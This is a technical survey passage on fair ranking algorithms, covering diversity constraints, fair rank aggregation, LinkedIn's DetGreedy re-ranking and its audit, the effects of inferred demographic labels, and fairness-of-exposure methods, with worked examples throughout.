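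With a single attribute, the best permitted ranking never places anyone below a lower-scoring member of the same group. Treating each combination of sex and race as a separate group would restore this property, but four places are too few to include all six combinations.

In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) proposed spreading the unfairness more evenly. Their simpler measure divides the lowest score selected from a group by the highest score rejected from it. A ratio of 1 or more means the group's best members got its places, and the table below shows all such ratios as 1. The method makes the lowest ratio of any group as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then uses an integer programme, an optimisation in which the variables must be whole numbers, to find the ranking with the highest utility that achieves these ratios.

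In the example, this gives places to the White man with 19, the White woman with 16, a Black man with 11 and the Asian woman with 6. The utility falls by one more point, to 52.

| Group | Ratio at utility 53 | Ratio at utility 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| White | 1 | 0.89 |
| Black | 0.91 | 1 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The survey gives the women's first ratio as 10/16, but the lowest-scoring woman selected has 6, so the ratio should be 6/16, or 0.38, by the definition. It barely improves after balancing, because the woman with 6 is still selected while one with 15 is not. A second measure improves more, rising from 0.24 to 0.39 for women. For each selected member of a group, it takes everyone in the group who scores at least as high and calculates the share of their combined score held by those selected. The group's result is the lowest of these shares.

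Percentages in such comparisons depend on where the score scale starts. In the original example by Yang and colleagues, every score is 80 points higher. The same people are selected, and the limits still reduce utility by 15 points, but the utility loss is 3.9% instead of 22%, and the women's first ratio is 0.90 instead of 0.38.

Yang and colleagues tested balancing on two datasets. The first covers 5,110 people from a US survey of medical spending, scored by number of visits for care and grouped by race and age. The second covers 51 US computer science departments, scored by publications and grouped by size and region. All losses in the table are percentages of the utility achieved without limits.

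| Data | Places | Loss from limits | Extra loss from balancing the ratio | Extra loss from balancing the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 20–100 | 28–34% | 3–7% | 1–5% |
| Departments | 8–16 | 11–20% | 1–3% | 0–9% |

Before balancing, some groups in the medical data scored below 0.1 on each measure, and young people and American Indians scored lowest. Balancing raised the lowest values, partly by lowering those for White people. Yang and colleagues describe the extra loss as quite small. That fits the medical data, but for the three shortest lists of departments, balancing the second measure caused about half as much loss again as the limits themselves.

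Even with one attribute, limits can cause unfairness within groups if an employer must decide on each applicant before meeting the next. In an example from the survey, an employer wants one man and one woman, and the applicants arrive in this order: man (score 7), woman (4), man (8), woman (5), man (9), woman (3). A standard strategy uses the first few interviews only to set a score to beat. If the first two interviews set a common score of 7, the employer hires the man with 8, rejects the woman with 5, and then has to hire the woman with 3 because she is the last one left. If each sex has its own score to beat, the woman with 5 has to beat only 4, and the employer hires her.

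### Combining several judges' rankings

Sometimes the members of a committee each provide a ranking, and there is no common score. Fair rank aggregation is the problem of finding the permitted ranking with the smallest total distance from the members' rankings. The distance can be the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of candidates whose order is swapped, or the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate has moved. Moving B1 and B2 up to third and fourth place gives a Kendall tau distance of 5 and a footrule of 10. The footrule is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance.

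A simple method replaces each judge's ranking with the nearest permitted one and keeps whichever of these has the smallest total distance from the judges' original rankings. This total is at most three times the minimum any permitted ranking can achieve. The judge whose ranking is closest to the best permitted ranking is some distance d from it, and d is no more than the average judge's distance. The permitted ranking nearest to that judge's is at most d away from it, so it is at most 2d from the best one. Using it instead of the best one therefore adds at most 2d per judge, which comes to at most twice the minimum in total.

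*Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) reduced the best known approximation factor for the footrule from three to two. It also gave the first exact polynomial-time algorithm for choosing and ordering only the top k. Both results apply to disjoint groups with limits on the first k places.

The top-k algorithm calculates a penalty for putting each candidate in each place, then solves a linear programme. Computers can solve linear programmes quickly, but the solution may split a place between candidates, and rounding the fractions can break the limits. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a best solution without fractions always exists in this case, and their algorithm finds it.

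For a full ranking, the algorithm first chooses a permitted top k and then arranges everyone else to keep the footrule distance as small as possible. Upward and downward moves cover the same total number of places, so the footrule distance is twice the total upward movement. Measured this way, each step adds no more than the distance of the best full ranking, so the total is within a factor of two of the best.

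In experiments with seven users' rankings of 268 films, grouped by genre, the total distance was within 2–3% of the minimum. With 25 experts' rankings of American football players, grouped by conference, it was within 1%. The simple method's totals were clearly higher on both datasets. Neither experiment used protected attributes.

Aggregation is harder under the Kendall tau distance. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* proves that limits make it NP-hard even with two judges. Without limits, the two-judge case is easy because either judge's ranking is optimal. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025) had already achieved an approximation factor of two for this distance, and a more practical version guaranteed 18/7. In the same experiments, their footrule algorithm came within about 2% of that version's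 Kendall tau totals.

*MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) handles overlapping groups by limiting a measure of unfairness instead of the number of group members in each prefix. For each group, it takes all pairs of one member and one non-member and calculates the share in which the member ranks higher, with 0.5 meaning parity. The user sets the largest acceptable gap in this share between the groups of each attribute, and between intersectional groups such as Black women. An exact algorithm then finds the permitted ranking closest to the judges' rankings, and three faster ones approximate it.

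Among the ten applicants, members of B rank higher in only one of the 25 mixed pairs, so the values are 0.04 for B and 0.96 for A. Moving B1 and B2 to third and fourth place raises B's value to 0.24. The top four then contain two people from each group, but the gap between the two values is still 0.52 because the other three members of B remain at the bottom.

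## LinkedIn Talent Search: re-ranking recruiters' search results

In 2018, LinkedIn began to apply minimums and maximums of this kind to recruiters' search results for job candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the system in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* and call it the first large-scale deployment of a fair ranking method in hiring. The system re-ranks the results of each search so that the shares of women and men in every prefix stay close to their shares among all matching candidates.

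### What recruiters see and where the target comes from

A recruiter enters criteria such as a job title, skills and a location. LinkedIn's search engine retrieves the members who match, machine-learned models score them by the likelihood of a successful hire, and the recruiter reads the ranked list page by page. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) explain in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that the score combines estimates of whether a person is qualified and whether they would respond to the recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), men often engage more aggressively with recruiters than women do, and list more skills at a lower level of proficiency. A model that learns from such behaviour can disadvantage women without anyone intending it.

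The system's target is the shares of women and men among the members who match the search, based on the gender it has inferred for each. If 48,000 women and 32,000 men match, about 60% of every prefix should be women. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so they regard this rule as a form of equal opportunity, in which qualified women and qualified men are equally likely to reach the top results. Demographic parity would instead use the shares among all members, whatever the job.

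This argument depends on the quality of the search criteria. If women list fewer of the skills they have than men do, fewer women match the search and the target for women falls. Re-ranking can't correct that, because its target is based on the candidates who matched.

### The greedy algorithm and its variants

In every prefix, a group's target share serves as both its minimum, rounded down, and its maximum, rounded up. LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, extends the greedy method for upper limits to cover minimums as well. If any group would fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring person from the groups in that position. Otherwise, it takes the highest scorer the maximums allow. With a 50% target, the ten applicants give:

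| Place | Minimum per group | Maximum per group | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A1 | Highest score |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | B1 | B is below its minimum |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A2 | Highest remaining score |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | B2 | B is below its minimum |

DetGreedy's top four are A1, B1, A2, B2, with the same 3.7% utility loss as proportional representation. With the same target, FA\*IR only moves B1 up to fourth, because it allows any shortfall that chance could explain, while DetGreedy allows only shortfalls from rounding. That rounding always favours the group with the higher scores. Here, B is half a person short of its target after the first and third places, and is never ahead of it.

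With four or more groups, DetGreedy can fail because two groups may need the same place. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the first two places go to the best-scoring people, one from each small group. The first three places must also include someone from each large group, since 40% of three is 1.2, which rounds down to one, but only one place is left.

Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with three groups. If two groups both needed the next place, their combined shortfall from exact proportions would equal the third group's surplus, which the maximum keeps below one person. But a group needs the next place only if its shortfall plus its target share is at least one. Since the two shortfalls add up to less than one, the two target shares would have to add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

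Three variants look further ahead. When no group is below its minimum, DetCons picks the group whose minimum will rise soonest, regardless of scores. DetRelaxed rounds the point at which each minimum rises to a whole place, which creates more ties, and breaks them by score. DetConstSort waits until a group's minimum rises and then puts that group's best remaining person in the next empty place. It moves this person up past anyone with a lower score, as long as nobody drops so far that their own group misses a minimum. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetConstSort always meets the minimums if each group has enough candidates. Their evidence for DetCons and DetRelaxed comes only from simulations.

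### Why LinkedIn re-ranks instead of retraining

LinkedIn's engineers gave practical reasons for correcting the finished ranking. A re-ranker works with any model, so it doesn't need rebuilding when the model changes, and other products can use it. It can also run as a separate service after LinkedIn filters the model's results, for example by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company. This filtering could unbalance a list that the model had balanced.

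The LinkedIn team also found it harder to remove bias from the training data or the model than to re-rank the results, because other features can reveal a person's gender and the features change over time. They still thought this was worth doing, with re-ranking as a fail-safe. Exact proportions were also easier to explain than a significance test. A recruiter who learns that 40% of the sales associates in a city are women will see about the same share in the top results.

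### The simulations and the A/B test

Geyik and colleagues simulated a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. Every group had 100 candidates, scores and target shares were random, and each algorithm produced a list of 100. DetGreedy met every minimum with two or three groups but missed more as the number of groups grew, while the three variants never missed one. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG, and all four algorithms came much closer to the targets than ranking by score. The scores had the same distribution in every group, so the simulations did not test what happens when scores understate one group's quality.

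LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its simplicity and high utility, and because gender has few enough values for the guarantee to hold. The company ran an A/B test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters for three weeks in 2018. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the other half saw the model's original order.

The test used two measures of fairness. The first was whether a search was representative, meaning that no gender fell below its minimum in any prefix of the results. The second was skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its target share. Skew is zero when the group is at its target and negative when it is underrepresented. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group.

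| Measure | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Representative searches | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all recruiters. If the test results use natural logarithms, as the definition specifies, the worst-off gender rose from about 77% of its target share to 99%. But the paper's worked example gives the logarithm of one half as −0.3, which is the base-10 value. If the test results also use base 10, the rise was from 55% to 97%.

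The unchanged message counts are good evidence that recruiters didn't find the new lists less useful. Geyik and colleagues do not report whether women received more messages or were more likely to get jobs, so the test shows that the re-ranking changed who appeared near the top, but not whether it changed who benefited. The fairness figures also depend on the genders LinkedIn inferred. If the test used the same gender labels to re-rank people and to check the result, it could not detect errors in those labels.

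### Later changes and an outside audit

LinkedIn has since described a broader approach, which Behzad and colleagues summarise. The company checks whether the same score means the same thing for different groups, looks for the causes of disparities, and prefers corrections that do not use demographic data. It has also described "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when a group is underrepresented and suggest changes to the search filters, but the auditors never saw one. They warn that their account of the ranking system relies on publications several years old, and that LinkedIn may have changed the system since.

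Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn without its permission, using a cheaper version of the recruiter product. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 different searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the results matched their manual labels in 95% of 5,700 cases.

In nearly every job-specific search, women were underrepresented in the first 25 results compared with the full list. The gap had almost disappeared by about result 75 to 100. For the 12 searches with the most complete data, average MinSkew at 25, 50, 75 and 100 results was significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011.

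Rounding explains some of this. If women make up 30% of the pool, their exact share of 25 places is 7.5, and DetGreedy allows seven, which gives a skew of −0.07. But even after the auditors subtracted the best skew attainable at each cut-off, women were still clearly underrepresented at the very top. Errors in the auditors' gender labels could also lower MinSkew, since it is the skew of the worse-off group, but random errors wouldn't so consistently make women the worse-off group. The auditors conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some demographic re-ranking and that it works less well at the top. They could not tell whether the algorithm had changed or whether LinkedIn's gender labels differed from theirs.

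The auditors also repeated searches over five days. Women in the first 25 or 50 places were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of those places on a later day. Some of those who dropped out may have found jobs, but the auditors could not check this. A re-ranker that balances each list separately would not prevent such a difference, because it can meet the same target each day with different women.

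The audit's searches covered only people within three steps of the account holder's network and may not resemble real recruiters' searches. The automated race labels agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, so the findings on gender are much more reliable than those on race.

### What wrong labels do

A re-ranker needs a group label for every person, but companies often lack these labels, partly because privacy rules and laws limit their collection. Many companies therefore infer them from names or photographs.

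One wrong label can undo the correction. If the system labels B1 as a member of A, the pool appears to contain six members of A and four of B, so the target for B falls to 40%. DetGreedy then selects A1, A2, B2, A3. Group B gets one place instead of two, and it goes to B2, who scored lower than B1. If the system instead labels A1 as a member of B, the top four are A1, A2, A3, B1, because A1 takes a place meant for B.

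Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) studied this problem with DetConstSort in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. In simulations with three or four groups, fairness fell as the demographic labels became less accurate, and at some error rates the re-ranked list was less fair than the original. They then ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 company founders and 1,115 equestrians, using several tools to infer race and gender from names or faces. Their reference labels were self-identified gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in photographs.

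The damage depended on which people the tools mislabelled. Among the chess players, one tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. These 17 men took places meant for Hispanic men, whose representation fell below its level in the original ranking. Among the founders, another tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men as White or Asian. Black men then appeared to be underrepresented, so the algorithm moved two with low scores to very high places, and Black men ended up overrepresented.

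NDCG in the chess data barely changed whether or not the re-ranking achieved fairness, so a company that monitored only utility would not notice if the re-ranking failed. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

### Limits that allow for uncertainty

In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) replace each label with a probability. Suppose a tool gives every member of B an 80% chance of belonging to B and every member of A a 20% chance. The plain top four then contain an expected 3.2 members of A and 0.8 of B, while A1, B1, A2, B2 contain an expected two of each. The method maximises utility subject to upper limits on these expected numbers in every prefix, and it can also handle overlapping groups.

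The limits need some slack because the true group counts vary around their expected values. If everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to each of two groups, the first two people will come from the same group half the time, whatever the order. Longer prefixes vary less in relative terms, so the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that with high probability the resulting ranking exceeds the original limits by at most a factor of this order, and that no method can do much better.

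The theorem's constants are large, however. For equal representation of two groups in a list of 25, with a 10% chance of failure, they allow more than 20 times the limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a single page of results. In the experiments, the researchers used a rule of thumb to set a much smaller slack.

In each experiment, each method chose 25 candidates from 500, and the researchers rated the fairness of the result from 0 to 1, with 1 for equal representation. In the first experiment, 40% of the people labelled as minority members were mislabelled, compared with 10% of those labelled as majority members. The new method had a fairness rating of about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum utility. Ranking by score alone had a rating of 0.75. Under strict limits, DetGreedy and two other standard methods had ratings of 0.68 or less, so their rankings were less fair than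 the uncorrected one.

With race and gender inferred from chess players' names, the standard methods did improve on the original ranking, scoring about 0.61, while the new method scored about 0.67. The inferred probabilities were poor. Only 31% of the people assigned more than a 75% chance of being non-White men actually were. The new method kept its advantage even though the theory behind it assumes correct probabilities.

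Ghosh and colleagues object that limits on expected numbers make rankings fair on average, but any single list may still be unfair. They consider this acceptable for online dating but possibly not for hiring, where one list can determine who gets an interview.

### Re-ranking compared with fair learning to rank

Wrong labels also affect methods that build fairness into a model. In *Hidden or Inferred*, Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024) compared DetConstSort with DELTR, which penalises unequal exposure during training. They used data on law students, basketball players, criminal defendants and marathon runners, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained the models on correct labels, then flipped between 0% and 100% of the labels in the test data, in steps of ten percentage points.

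DELTR's rankings became less fair on three of the four datasets as errors in the sex labels increased, because it gave the score boost meant for the disadvantaged group to the wrong people. Re-ranking was less affected by these errors. Both approaches gave more equal exposure than ignoring sex when no more than about 15–20% of labels were wrong, though the paper's general advice uses a stricter threshold of 10%.

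Part of this robustness arises because the experiment set DetConstSort's targets from the inferred labels. When every label was wrong, the groups and their targets swapped together. If the original scores did not depend on the labels, the ranking was exactly the same as with perfect labels. A company with a fixed target, such as 40% women, would not get this benefit.

The design also helps explain why these results look more favourable than those of Ghosh and colleagues. Olulana and colleagues used two groups and, in their main experiment, flipped the same share of labels in each. Ghosh and colleagues used combinations of race and gender, some of them very small, and real tools that mislabelled some groups more than others. When a group is small, a few people wrongly labelled as members can take all the places meant for it. Re-ranking may therefore work better than DELTR when labels are wrong,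 but still harm the people it is meant to help.

### When labels are missing

Inference tools also leave some people unlabelled, and how they are handled can matter more than the tool's mistakes. Olulana and colleagues assigned them all to the disadvantaged group so that none of its members would miss out. For the basketball players, the most cautious tool made no mistakes but labelled only 40% of the test set. Counting everyone else as women mislabelled 464 men, which made 47% of all labels wrong.

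Another option is to treat "unknown" as a separate group, as Geyik and colleagues do when they list possible values of gender. DetGreedy can handle this third group, but it balances men and women only among people whose gender is known. If most of the high-scoring people in the unknown group are men, the list can still favour men.

Zehlike and colleagues point out that methods that correct the training data often rely on a measure of how similar two people are, so they can work with little or no information about groups.

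When labels are scarce, unfairness is easier to measure than to correct, because measuring it requires labels for only a sample of people. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) label a random sample that favours people near the top, where position matters most. They weight each person by the inverse of their chance of being sampled, so someone with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten people. This gives an unbiased estimate of a group's share or exposure without labelling everyone.

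LinkedIn has a similar problem with race, which only about 6% of its US members have reported. Behzad and colleagues describe how the company estimates probabilities of race from surnames, locations and its survey of members. It combines these estimates in encrypted form to measure disparities between groups, then discards the individual estimates. LinkedIn can therefore check its rankings without giving anyone a fixed racial label, but DetGreedy requires such a label for each person it ranks.

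## Fairness of exposure: dividing users' attention between groups

LinkedIn's re-ranker controls the shares of women and men in every prefix, but a list can meet such targets and still give one group more attention. In the order A1, B1, A2, B2 and so on, every even-numbered prefix is half A and half B, but a member of A is always first. Metric-based methods measure such differences. Early ones compared group shares in successive prefixes, while later ones estimate how much attention each group receives.

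### Comparing group shares, with more weight on the top

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three measures that compare a group's share of the top 10, top 20 and so on with its share of the pool. Their preferred measure is rKL:

rKL = (1/Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of D(i) / log₂ i

D(i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the groups, where p is a group's share of the first i places and q is its share of the pool. With base-2 logarithms, if B makes up half the pool, D(i) is 0 when B has half of the first i places, 0.19 when it has a quarter and 1 when it has none. Dividing by log₂ i gives early prefixes more weight. Z is the largest possible total, so rKL runs from 0 (fair) to 1.

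A list of ten has only one cut-off at multiples of ten, and there the shares always match the pool. With a cut-off after every second place instead, the running example gives:

| Ranking | rKL |
|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 1.00 |
| FA\*IR, with B1 in fourth place | 0.75 |
| B1 and B2 in third and fourth place | 0.63 |
| Strict alternation, with either group first | 0 |

The other two measures replace D(i) with simpler differences. rND uses the absolute difference between the two shares. It has a kink at zero, which makes it awkward for methods that improve a ranking in small steps. rKL is smoother and also works with more than two groups. rRD compares the ratio of protected to other candidates. Yang and Stoyanovich found rRD meaningful only when the protected group makes up at most half of the pool and is not favoured.

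Values of different measures are not comparable. When the researchers ranked the people in the COMPAS data by number of prior arrests, with race as the protected attribute, rND was 0.23 and rKL only 0.04. rKL also doesn't show which group is underrepresented. Geyik and colleagues point out that their own version has the same value whether women or men are underrepresented to a given extent. Researchers still use rKL, for example in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), which tests ways to estimate it for several groups when nobody has labelled their members.

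### From places to attention

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start from position bias, the fraction of users who examine the candidate at a given rank. Platforms can measure it with eye tracking or by swapping results and watching how clicks change. Singh and Joachims assume it is proportional to the usual logarithmic discount. A candidate's exposure is the position bias at their rank. A group's exposure is the average over its members, so a large group does not appear favoured just because of its size.

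In the plain ranking of the ten applicants, average exposure is 0.584 for group A and 0.325 for group B. Strict alternation starting with A1 brings the averages closer, to 0.504 and 0.404, but a gap remains even though rKL is zero for that ranking.

Small differences in quality can produce large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims give the example of six job applicants, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Relevance means the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable. The groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, but if the men take the first three places, their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39.

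### A linear programme and a lottery

No fixed order gives both groups of applicants exactly the same exposure, because one group must have the first place. A lottery can do it. If a coin toss decides which group starts the alternation, both groups average 0.454. Singh and Joachims describe such lotteries with a matrix P, in which P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i takes place j. For the coin toss, the part of the matrix that covers the first four places is:

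| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row of the full matrix adds up to 1, because each person gets exactly one place, and so does every column. With u(i) for the candidate's score and v(j) for the position bias, the exposure of candidate i is the sum over all places of P(i, j) × v(j). The method maximises expected utility:

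sum over all i and j of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

Each row and column of P must add up to 1, no probability may be negative, and the matrix must satisfy a fairness rule, such as equal average exposure for A and B. The objective and constraints are linear in P, so this is a linear programme. Working with P keeps the problem small, because the matrix for ten people has only 100 entries, while there are 3,628,800 ways to rank them.

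The solution is a table of probabilities, and users need an actual list. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that any such matrix is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. The standard way to find them is:

1. Find a ranking that uses only entries of the matrix above zero.
2. Give it a probability equal to the smallest of those entries.
3. Subtract that amount from each entry the ranking used, and repeat until nothing is left.

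N candidates need at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, which is 82 for ten candidates. The system draws one of these rankings for each user. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same ranking.

This method uses exposure, a metric, as a constraint. It fixes the exposure each group must get rather than weighing fairness against utility, then finds the most useful lottery over rankings that meets the requirement.

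The coin toss equalises exposure but falls slightly short of maximum utility. Under the equal-exposure rule, the linear programme is equivalent to adding the same bonus to every score in B and settling ties by lottery. In the example, the bonus is 15 points, which ties B1 with A1, B2 with A2 and B3 with A3. A4, with 82, stays ahead of B4, who now has 80, and A5 stays ahead of B5. Exposure is equal if B wins all three ties 53% of the time. The discounted utility loss over all ten places is then 1.83%, compared with 1.84% for the coin toss.

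### Equal exposure, merit and impact

Singh and Joachims tried three fairness rules. The first, demographic parity, gives both groups the same average exposure, whatever their scores. The second, which they call disparate treatment, makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average score. The third, disparate impact, makes each group's average click rate proportional to its average score, assuming that the chance of a click is exposure times relevance.

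The table applies the rules to the ten applicants, treating a score of 80 as an 80% chance of being relevant. The policies below the first row all alternate strictly between the groups and differ only in how often group B comes first. They all meet their targets, but solving the linear programme might give slightly more useful lotteries.

| Policy | B starts | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Utility loss |
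|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | – | 0.584 | 0.325 | 0% |
| Alternation with A first | 0% | 0.504 | 0.404 | 0.8% |
| Exposure in proportion to mean score | 3% | 0.501 | 0.408 | 0.9% |
| Clicks in proportion to mean score | 48% | 0.457 | 0.452 | 1.8% |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.454 | 0.454 | 1.8% |
| Equal clicks | 92% | 0.413 | 0.496 | 2.7% |

The mean scores are 86 for A and 70 for B, so proportional exposure is almost the same as always starting with A. The impact rule comes out close to equal exposure because a click rate already depends on relevance, and dividing it by the group's mean score largely cancels this out. If everyone within a group had the same score, the impact rule would require exactly equal exposure. Requiring equal click rates is much stricter, because B would need extra exposure to make up for its lower scores.

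Zehlike and colleagues criticise the name "disparate impact" because in law the term refers to unequal outcomes for groups, without any adjustment for measured relevance. They class the two rules that use relevance under "what you see is what you get", and equal exposure under "we are all equal".

Some exposure targets are impossible to meet. Even if all five members of A came first, their average exposure would be only 1.85 times that of B, so proportional exposure would be impossible if A's mean score were twice B's. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group to widen the range of possible exposure ratios.

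### What the rules cost in the first experiments

In a version of the six-applicant example, equal exposure lowered discounted utility by 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803. The loss depends on the gap in relevance between the groups. Singh and Joachims note that the lottery would be the same if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men's about 0.8, and the loss would then be about 21%.

They also ranked 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as relevance. The plain ranking was already almost proportional, so the treatment rule changed little. Equal exposure raised the disadvantaged source's highest-ranked article from fifth place to first or second. It reduced utility the most of the three rules, followed by the impact rule. These demonstrations are small and treat relevance as known. In practice, a model predicts relevance, and Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) point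 out in *Fairness in Search Systems* that the linear programme inherits the model's errors.

Group averages can also hide large differences between individuals. Under the coin toss, A1's expected exposure is 0.815 and A5's is 0.295, so A1 gets 2.8 times as much exposure as A5 for a score only 1.2 times as high.

### Paying back attention over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each person instead of each group. Since no single list can achieve it, they look at a series of rankings. Over the whole series, each person's share of the attention should equal their share of the relevance:

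unfairness = sum over all people of |attention so far − relevance so far|

This is amortised fairness, in which a later ranking can make up for a shortfall in an earlier one. Among the ten applicants, A1 has 12.2% of the total score but gets 22.0% of the attention in the plain ranking, as measured with the logarithmic discount. B1 has 10.3% of the score and gets 8.5% of the attention. A simple version of the method sorts people by the attention they are owed, including their share for the next ranking. B1 would then come first in the second ranking, followed by A5 and B2.

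For each new ranking, the full method of Biega and colleagues uses an integer programme to choose the order that most reduces unfairness while keeping NDCG above a floor θ. Singh and Joachims instead maximise utility under a fairness constraint. If every individual receives proportional attention, every group does too.

The main experiments used 1,728 to 4,529 Airbnb listings in each of three cities, with guests' ratings as relevance, and about 20,000 rankings per city. When the plain ranking was repeated unchanged, unfairness grew by the same amount each time. If only first place attracted attention and there was no quality floor, unfairness returned almost to zero once every listing had been ranked first, which took 3,944 rankings in Boston. Strict quality floors allowed less correction, and under some of them unfairness began to grow steadily again, partly because the programme was limited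 to 100 candidates at a time to save computing time. Sequences of different searches were easier to balance than one repeated search because the listings' relevance varied and more of them were tied at the top.

The results suggest that amortisation works when searches are frequent and many candidates are about equally good. In data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each person appeared in relatively few rankings, so it took longer for them to get a fair share. On synthetic data where relevance fell exponentially and only first place counted, a quality floor of 0.5 or higher prevented any improvement.

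A later method by Morik and colleagues replaces the integer programme with a correction to the scores. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) describes the correction as zero for whoever has had the most exposure relative to merit, and growing over time for people still short of exposure. Fang and colleagues report that unfairness under such a rule converges to zero.

### Expected exposure for equally relevant candidates

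If attention is added up across different searches, a nurse who gets too little attention in searches for nurses could get it back in searches for accountants. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* by judging each search separately. They hold that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure, meaning average exposure over repeated runs of the same search.

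Every fixed ranking with ties in relevance breaks the principle that equally relevant items should get equal exposure. Suppose four items are equally relevant and each place gets half the attention of the one above. A fixed order gives them exposures of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while a random order gives each an average of 0.469. The target is the average exposure each item would have if the system chose at random among all rankings that put more relevant items first. The loss is the sum of squared differences between actual and target exposure. It can be split into a disparity part, which is lower when exposure is more even, and a relevance part, which rewards exposure for relevant items.

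This target differs from exposure in proportion to merit. The ten applicants all have different scores, so only the plain ranking, which orders them by score, is fair by this standard. If the committee treats everyone with 80 or more as equally good, A1 to A4 and B1 fill the first five places in random order. B1's exposure then rises from 0.387 to 0.590, and group B's average rises from 0.325 to 0.373. Whether the plain ranking meets the standard therefore depends on how coarsely the committee grades applicants.

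Diaz and colleagues used a Plackett–Luce model to produce lotteries from existing scores. The model draws an item for first place with probability proportional to score^α, removes it, draws the second from the rest, and so on. When α is 0, every order is equally likely, and as α increases, the lists approach the plain ranking. With α = 1, A1 comes first 12% of the time and B1 10%. With α = 10, A1 comes first 38% of the time and B1 7%.

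On archived search results and film recommendations, this lottery gave more relevant results at every level of disparity than randomly swapping pairs of items. An ordinary accuracy measure applied to the original rankings did not distinguish the two methods. The test of group fairness divided web pages into bands by PageRank, a measure of a page's importance, as a stand-in for demographic groups. None of the experiments used protected groups of people.

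The 2020 TREC shared test of fair search systems soon adopted the idea, requiring several rankings per search and scoring them by expected exposure (*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, 2021). *Towards FairRAG* (2026) uses the same kind of lottery to choose documents for a language model to use. Developers can also build exposure into a model's training, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) does.

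When a ranking policy is random, averaging the ratio of two groups' exposures can give a different result from dividing their average exposures. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) considers two people, one from each group, with a coin toss deciding who ranks first. Their expected exposures are equal, but the ratio of exposures is 0.63 in one ranking and 1.58 in the other, which averages 1.11 instead of 1. Anyone who uses ratios should therefore average the exposures before dividing.

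### If the attention model is wrong

All these calculations depend heavily on how much attention each place is assumed to receive. Under the logarithmic discount, group B gets 36% of all attention in the plain ranking. Biega and colleagues also used a steeper model, in which attention halves with each place and stops after the fifth. Under that model, B gets 3%, all of it from B1 in fifth place.

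Equal exposure by coin toss doesn't require knowing which model is right. Because the two groups swap places, they get equal attention on average under any model that depends only on position. Proportional exposure is more sensitive to the choice of model. B would have to come first 36% of the time to get its proportional share under the steeper model, compared with 3% under the logarithmic discount.

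Attention may also depend on more than position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that stands out visually draws more attention than its position would predict and changes how much attention the other items get. To address this, the paper's method makes users less likely to see rankings whose exposure is unknown. A platform with good click records can estimate such effects, but an employer with a one-off list of applicants usually can't.

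### Equal chances on an unequal day

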